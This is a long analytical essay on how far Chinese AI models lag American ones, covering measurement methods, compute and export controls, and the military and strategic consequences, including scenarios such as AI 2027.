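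V3 is a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary network, every weight helps to process every token. V3 has 671 billion weights, but most of them belong to small sub-networks called experts. In a typical layer, the model picks eight of 256 experts for each token and also runs one that is always on, so only about 37 billion weights are active at a time. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in training is

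compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If all 671 billion weights had been active, training would have taken 18 times as many. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights at once would also have been more capable.

DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the chips can multiply them about twice as fast, but they are less precise, and the rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and adding up the results at higher precision. In its trials, training this way changed the model's training error by less than 0.25%.

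For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward r, which might be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to its "advantage":

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

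If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. Comparing answers within a group takes less compute than the usual method, which trains a second large network to estimate how well the first is doing.

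These savings were impressive but in line with progress in the rest of the field. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, more than six times as many as V3, yet V3 scores higher on Epoch's capability index. Matching GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute 21 months later would require an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Because V3 outperformed GPT-4, the actual gain was larger, but it still fits the field's range of 2.5 to ten times a year.

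R1 is the more striking case because Elon Musk's company xAI released a much larger training effort, Grok 3, only a month later. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1, yet without reasoning it scored slightly lower, at 138.7 to R1's 139.3. Training a model to reason evidently made up for a great deal of compute at that point. DeepSeek published its methods and the weights of both models, so American developers could learn from them too.

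### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, which many people took as the price of catching up with OpenAI. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. Nearly all of that time went on the main training run, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the model to handle long texts took 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training that made it a useful assistant took 5,000.

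The same report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. If DeepSeek used most of its compute on experiments, as MiniMax and Zhipu AI do, its total compute bill was more than twice the published figure. The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 is not included either, though DeepSeek later put its cost at only $294,000, again for chip time alone.

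The $5.6 million is therefore a believable cost for one successful training run by a company that already had the chips, staff and results from earlier experiments. A state that started with none of these would have to spend far more to catch up.

### How to measure a lag

To measure a follower's lag, researchers score all the models on one scale and count the time from when the leader first reached the follower's best score to when the follower did.

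The scale usually comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. CAISI (2026) calculates the chance that model i will solve task j as

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. Finding the values that best fit all the results lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's index works similarly but uses scores on whole tests and also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

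Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. The American record reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and first passed 151.6 on 18 November with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5, which it narrowly beat. If progress was steady between the two American models, K2.6 was just under seven months behind.

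The lag also grows between Chinese releases. On 19 April the best Chinese model on the index was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, with a score of 149.9, which GPT-5 had passed more than eight months earlier. K2.6 cut the lag to five months overnight. Measuring the gap just after a major Chinese release therefore understates China's typical lag.

All of these figures are calendar lags, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) also estimates the catch-up time to the leader's present level. Catch-up time matters more to a government worried about what its rival has just built, but it is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast.

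### The competing measurements

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which measured the gap for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap came early, as GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. American companies developed every model that ranked first overall during this period.

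Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is now nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. From January to late May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. But Epoch AI's estimate treats an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months, close to the long-run Chinese average of seven.

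CAISI estimated a longer gap than Epoch AI did. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. K2.6, released in the same week, also scored close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The two organisations largely agree on how good the best Chinese models were that spring, and much of the difference between their estimates comes from how they convert performance into months.

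The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as evidence that the gap was widening. CAISI did not claim this in its written findings, which put the usual American lead at roughly eight months. The Decoder also noted that an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a fairly constant gap. CAISI's next result suggested a smaller one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, which Zhipu AI released on 16 June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. At cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

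Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, prompted new claims that China had caught up. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, until about March 2027, a lag of 11 months (range roughly nine to 14).

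Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, compares scores on a set of tests called LiveBench. It put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May, then 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was down to about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

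| Measurement | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Stanford | Best of each country, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (4 for cyber) |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
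| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% |

### Why the measurements disagree

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it performed at the level of a model eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so selective reporting or a faulty installation is unlikely to explain its larger estimate of the gap.

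Some of the scores from CAISI's evaluation show where the gap lies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

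The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models. CAISI's estimates of overall ability imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.8% of the time, a gap of about three percentage points that would be hard to detect. If V4 Pro solves a task 30% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 86% of the time, a gap of 56 points.

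Developers also train their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Zhipu AI placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but on PortBench, which it could not have been trained on, it scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

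Kimi K3's results vary widely by subject. Moonshot published 35 scores, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that most of these tests covered images and agentic work, and none covered cyber skills, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

A country can be weeks behind at building web pages but much further behind in cyber skills, which matter more than most to a rival government. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, K3 never took full control of a program through one of its security flaws in 41 attempts, while the best models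 did so in about 20.

The percentages are the weakest guide to the gap. Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The best models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, meaning users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. This small advantage may understate the gap in ability, because ordinary users rarely ask for anything that only the best model can do. The percentage also has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

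LiveBench tests models on questions with definite answers, which makes it a better basis for comparison, but its scores still cannot be converted into a time gap. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's model therefore lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

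All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not release o3 until April 2025. People who thought in January that DeepSeek had caught up were comparing R1 with the models OpenAI had released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before outsiders did. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have tended to release theirs quickly.

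Most of these problems make the gap look smaller than it is, but some could make it look larger. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, and its results can depend on details of the set-up. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu AI recommended. Such errors probably could not explain the large differences on the hardest tests.

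### Did DeepSeek narrow the gap for good?

Epoch AI's scores show how long Chinese developers took to beat particular American models. The last row uses scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3.

| American model | Released | When a Chinese model scored higher | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | July 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen3) | 7–8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | January 2026 (Kimi K2.5) | 9 months |
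| GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 8 months |

These dates are approximate. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the true times could differ by months. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point of o1 in May 2025, and GLM-5.2 may have matched Gemini 3 Pro a month before K3 did. But it is fairly clear that the time to catch up fell from over a year to about eight months and then stayed there.

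DeepSeek's near-parity in January 2025 was therefore brief. The gap on Epoch AI's index had roughly tripled by November and averaged eight points in the first five months of 2026, though it has stayed much smaller than in 2023. DeepSeek does not account for all of the narrowing since then, because the gap had been shrinking for more than a year before R1. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. Epoch AI's data suggest that both halves of that comparison are exaggerated.

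China's progress also no longer depends on one company. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, and gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro the same rating in April 2026. When Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 in June, CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model in the world. If one of these developers failed, another would probably keep the gap from growing much.

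The gap may have narrowed a little during 2026. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, and the LiveBench gap shrank steadily until the autumn. Neither trend is strong evidence, since CAISI's estimates come from two models and LiveBench measures only part of what matters.

News from late November, however, suggests the gap may widen. New American chip rules and tighter blocks on distillation are delaying Chinese models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according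 to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still five months behind at release and no other Chinese company filled the gaps, lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would raise the average lag from eight months to 11.

The best estimate for late 2026 is that the leading Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best commercially available American models. The lag is shorter for everyday work and longer for the hardest tasks, and longer still if the comparison includes models that American companies have not released.

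China thus reaches any given level of AI quickly, but it has not caught up with the United States overall. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models went through all 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025 without catching up. In the earlier worked example, λ was the chance per quarter of catching up. If λ had been 1/3, the figure used for a fast follower, the probability of going 12 quarters without catching up would have been below 1%. With λ at 0.2, it would have been 7%. China's record looks more like that of a follower that copies quickly but stays a steady distance behind.

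## Does holding the same model give the same power?

If China stole the best American model tomorrow, its lag would fall from several months to zero, but American developers would still have many times more computing power to run the same model. Delaney raises this as a counterpoint to the idea that China could safely rely on following closely. Lennart Heim develops the point in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), arguing that a focus on whether China can match American models misses what leadership in AI consists of. With ten times the compute, the United States could run ten times as many "AI workers".

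### Two states with identical weights

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The leader has a million AI chips and the lagging state has 100,000 of the same kind. Both have the same model weights. Each chip can run 20 copies of the model at once, each on its own task. Both states use half of their chips to run copies, a quarter to run experiments and a quarter to train the next model. One experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week, and the leader's next training run takes three months.

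| | Leader | Lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 10 million | 1 million |
| Experiments per year | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| Time to train the next model | 3 months | 30 months |

The two states are equal only until the leader finishes its next model. The lagging state would not spend 30 months on the same training run, because it could wait for better methods and more chips. But a tenfold gap in compute would still leave it 7 to 11 months behind, by the earlier formula, unless it steals the new model too.

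Even if the lagging state moved all its chips to training, it would have only 40% as many training chips as the leader. But it could match the leader in a narrow field. If the leader gave 5% of its chips to military hacking, the lagging state could do as much hacking by using half of its own. A government that cares most about one or two dangers, such as an attack on its nuclear command system, might find that acceptable.

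Ten times as many workers rarely produce ten times as much, because they duplicate each other's efforts or wait for the same equipment. A simple way to represent this is to assume that output grows in proportion to Nᵃ, where N is the number of copies and a is between 0 and 1. If bargaining power depended only on AI output, a lagging state with the same model and a tenth of the compute would get this share of whatever is in dispute:

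share = 1 / (1 + 10ᵃ)

The earlier worked example assumed that a lagging state would get back its half if it caught up. The next table replaces that half with the share from this formula. It keeps the fast follower's one-in-three chance of catching up each quarter and assumes that the lead never becomes permanent. The last column gives the largest loss from war, as a percentage of the stake, at which an attack would still be worthwhile.

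| a | Leader's output compared with the lagging state's | Lagging state's share after catching up | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 50% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 44% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 33% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 26% |

When a is zero, only the quality of the model matters, and copying removes nearly all the motive to attack. When a is 0.5, copying hardly helps, as the threshold of 26% is close to the 30% for a state that never catches up. The table exaggerates the effect of compute, since power also depends on soldiers, factories and allies, but it shows how much the case for copying depends on the value of a being small.

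The value of extra compute probably varies a lot between fields. Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among many copies of a model, so extra compute should help a great deal until the copies have found most of the flaws. It should help less with building a power station, which involves long periods that nobody can shorten by thinking. The value also depends on how many human workers a field already has. China has more than 700 million workers, so nine million extra AI workers on the American side would make little difference to a comparison of the two economies. They could make an enormous difference to hacking or AI research, where human experts are scarce.

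### How large the compute gap is

Researchers have to estimate each country's compute from evidence such as customs records and chip sales. Some of the most recent estimates are from Epoch AI, which traced chips from Taiwan. Nearly all advanced AI chips go there for packaging, a late stage of manufacture. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

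Other estimates come from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the Washington think tank CSIS (*Securing the AGI Laurel*), and the blog Astral Codex Ten (*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*). The smallest gap is in Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, which reports figures from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

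| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Total compute | not given | not given | 10 |
| 何, citing Epoch AI | AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 (forecast) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| Li, citing Wu | Computing capacity, 2026 | 46% | 21% | 2 |

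The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. CSIS counts chips, and notes that the gap in compute is larger than the gap in the number of chips. Wu's figures appear to include ordinary computing as well as AI. For running and training AI models, the most plausible ratio is between five and ten.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling need about 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips of the H100 class, Nvidia's leading design of 2022. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so a 10% share for China would be about 1.7 million. If Epoch AI missed all of the smuggled chips, the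 American advantage would fall from about seven times to between four and five, but it probably counted some of them.

Ownership figures also leave out rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A national total therefore measures what a state could use in an emergency if it diverted chips from video recommendations and ordinary business. A government that could divert chips faster than its rival would make up some of the difference in compute.

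Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would go from a seventh of the present American level to matching it in about 20 months. The United States would have far more by then, and its rising share of new chips suggests that the gap is widening.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The United States restricted this on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the restriction was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits on shipping chips to China.

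The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because smugglers might divert chips through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

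"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. That cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

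Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing. If the work between releases takes a fixed amount of compute, this would mean that Moonshot gets at least half of its compute from abroad. One source said that blocks on distillation had already delayed Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, and that the rule could delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

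These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot's assumes the worst case. Washington may grant licences, and data centres may get round the limits. Early signs suggest that companies in the market are taking the rule seriously. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had fallen by 7% since the end of October, though other things could have lowered the price. If American companies take over the rented chips, the rule will widen the gap both by reducing the computing power of Chinese companies and by increasing that of American ones.

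American policy has sometimes moved the other way. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The November rule also abolished an export-control category for model weights that the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. A Chinese official predicting how much compute China will have in three years therefore has to guess what Washington will do as well as what Chinese factories can make.

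### Doing more with fewer chips

The usual reply is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to use them better and gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. The first part has good evidence behind it. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 about several designs that make models cheaper to run. In an ordinary Transformer, each token is compared with every earlier token, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" uses only the earlier tokens that matter most. If each token were compared with only 2,000 others, there would be about 200 million comparisons, 25 times fewer, although a first pass that takes little compute still has to choose those tokens. A Moonshot design also greatly reduces the compute and memory needed for texts of up to a million tokens.

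More recently, while GLM-5.5 was late, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion weights. If that is right, Zhipu found a partial substitute for the larger model within the same month.

In the example of two states with identical weights, a method that let each chip run twice as many copies would reduce the lagging state's disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, but only until the leader adopted it too. DeepSeek publishes its designs, and Chan notes that Zhipu has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. American companies are free to do the same, which would restore the tenfold gap. Efficiency therefore makes the lagging state stronger but does little to narrow the leader's advantage, unless the lagging state keeps its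 methods secret or they suit its own chips especially well.

It is also unclear how much of this efficiency the shortage caused. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the different direction of Chinese AI to government policy as well as to constraints on the industry. DeepSeek's efficiency gains on V3 were within the normal range for the field, including developers with plenty of chips. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to smuggle and rent Nvidia chips, which they would not do if the shortage helped them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for these companies, so the same budget buys about five-eighths as much.

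Chinese chips are improving but are still a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Heim estimated in 2025 that it would take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to build, and China had no equal to Nvidia's software and networking for making so many chips work together. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Ascend chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

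Tighter controls may still help Huawei in the long run by removing its main competitor. In *AI*, a commentary written ten days after the rule took effect, Parekh (2026) describes Huawei as increasingly central to China's remaining supply. Wu forecasts that China will have 30% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. If it also had that share of AI chips, the compute gap would be temporary and China would have less reason to fight over it. But four years is a long time to wait if AI is advancing as fast as it has since 2022.

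### Turning a model into strength

A state can have an excellent model and enough chips and still fail to become much stronger. Its army also has to give the model accurate data, connect it to weapons and sensors, train its officers and change how they make decisions. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of an AI that comes up with a brilliant way to use swarms of drones. People still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small design questions, then thousands more as the armed forces learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and hide what they know. Fearon concludes that the most important military effect of AGI may be to help whichever state can reorganise its defence industry around it, and that the ability to do so depends more on government and society than on the AI.

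*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, is the best-known study of why stolen designs do not produce equal weapons. Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are so much more complex, although many scholars had expected globalisation and cyber espionage to make copying easy. Before the First World War, Germany could use its existing industry to build battleships that rivalled Britain's newest ones. A modern stealth fighter contains a vast number of parts that must work together under extreme conditions, and much of the knowledge of how to achieve this lies in the experience of the organisations that make it. China has struggled to match the American F-22, especially its engines, despite years of effort and extensive spying.

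Model weights avoid much of this difficulty. A copied file works exactly as well as the original, whereas a copied jet engine may crack. An advanced model might even make up for some of the engineers' missing experience by answering their questions.

The argument applies much better to the things around the model. Advanced chips are among the most complex products anyone makes, and China has found them hard to copy for the reasons Gilli and Gilli give. Running a huge cluster also takes practical knowledge, which was Linwei Ding's selling point to investors. A model that controls a missile or a submarine is part of a complex weapon, with the usual problems of making the parts work together.

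But the lagging state might be better at putting AI to use. A JPMorganChase report describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. Suppose China gets a given model seven months after the United States, but its factories need one year to put it to work and American ones need two. Chinese factories would be using the model 19 months after the United States first got it, and American factories after 24 months, so China would be ahead in production despite getting the model later.

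There is some evidence that China is strong in this area. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports the survey's finding that China does very well at using AI in the physical world. This matters for economic power and perhaps for making drones, but it is only weak evidence of whether the Chinese armed forces would adopt AI quickly.

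Fast adoption helps most if AI improves steadily. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrives. On that timescale, having models that are several months behind matters less than good organisation. The lag would matter more in hacking or AI research, where a state can use a new model almost immediately and compute is the main limit.

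### Theft in the "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes an imagined future that its writers thought plausible. In early 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little serious damage to the Chinese project. OpenBrain goes on to build much better systems, and China cannot keep up because it has only a small fraction of the world's AI compute. Within months, hardliners in the Communist Party are pushing for a move against Taiwan to cut off the American supply of chips.

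In this story, China steals the leader's models first and considers force later, because the theft makes it the leader's equal only briefly. It also shifts its attention from the leader's models to the leader's chips. A real state that can copy software but not hardware might do this too.

The scenario illustrates how theft might fail to remove the fear of falling behind, but it is not evidence that theft would fail. Its outcome depends heavily on assumptions about compute and how fast AI can improve itself. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, expected the American and Chinese shares of advanced chips to change little through 2027. If China adopted AI faster, or if extra compute brought sharply diminishing returns, the Chinese government could end up much less worried about falling behind.

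### What being behind would cost a nuclear power

If nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, as Fearon argues, the compute gap matters less. To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand, and the rival could make it harder with cheap decoys. The leader would still face these obstacles even if its extra compute let it run ten times as many AI workers as its rival.

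Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the dispute can win even if it is much weaker. A China with far less compute could therefore resist American demands that threatened its survival.

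A state that was behind in AI would be less secure in disputes over smaller stakes. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might be able to take marginal territory, or prevent a rival from taking it, at least until the rival adapted. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. For a Chinese government that was behind in AI, the most likely military loss would then be its chance of taking Taiwan by force. The government would care a great deal about that, but the loss would be much smaller than the near-total disempowerment in Delaney's argument.

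## Can a follower keep up once AI speeds up AI research?

The best Chinese models have stayed four to eight months behind the best American ones, but people did most of the research during that time. If AI systems take over much of it, progress could be several times faster, and a lag that a government can tolerate today might become dangerous.

### The same lag at a higher speed

How much weaker a follower is depends on both its lag in months and how fast the leader is moving. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, as in the earlier formula for a follower's lag. "Effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, then grows 12.5-fold a year, so the leader has 3.5 times as much of it as a follower six months behind. The table shows what would happen if AI sped up algorithmic progress while compute grew as before.

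| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Follower's disadvantage at a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the disadvantage at 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 months |
| 4 times as fast | 195 times | 14 times | 2.9 months |
| 10 times as fast | about 48,000 times | about 220 times | 1.4 months |

If progress is four times as fast, the follower has to halve its lag just to avoid falling further behind. The last row is extreme, since researchers might run out of improvements long before then.

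Whether the follower's time lag shrinks depends on why it is behind. A follower that lacks only compute gets each new method when the leader does, so its disadvantage stays the same and its time lag shortens as progress accelerates. A follower that has to make every discovery itself, or needs a fixed time to copy each one, keeps the same time lag while its disadvantage grows.

### Can the leader hoard its advances?

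Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could pull away even if AI progress had no sudden jumps. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. During the Industrial Revolution and after, a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to three years should be enough to do the same.

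The usual objection to the idea that one project could pull ahead is that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public ideas plus any it has found and kept secret. The project with the most secret ideas is ahead of every other project, even though the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, its lead keeps growing.

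To stay ahead, the leader must avoid leaks and manage without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo thought both were possible for a few years. Spying depends on people slowly gaining positions of trust, so it would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. Investors and parent companies also tolerate long periods of losses, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a single company is much easier to seal than a whole economy.

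Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, even with gradual progress. The argument relies heavily on a historical analogy, and one of its figures seems to be wrong. The post equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to match the 30-year benchmark.

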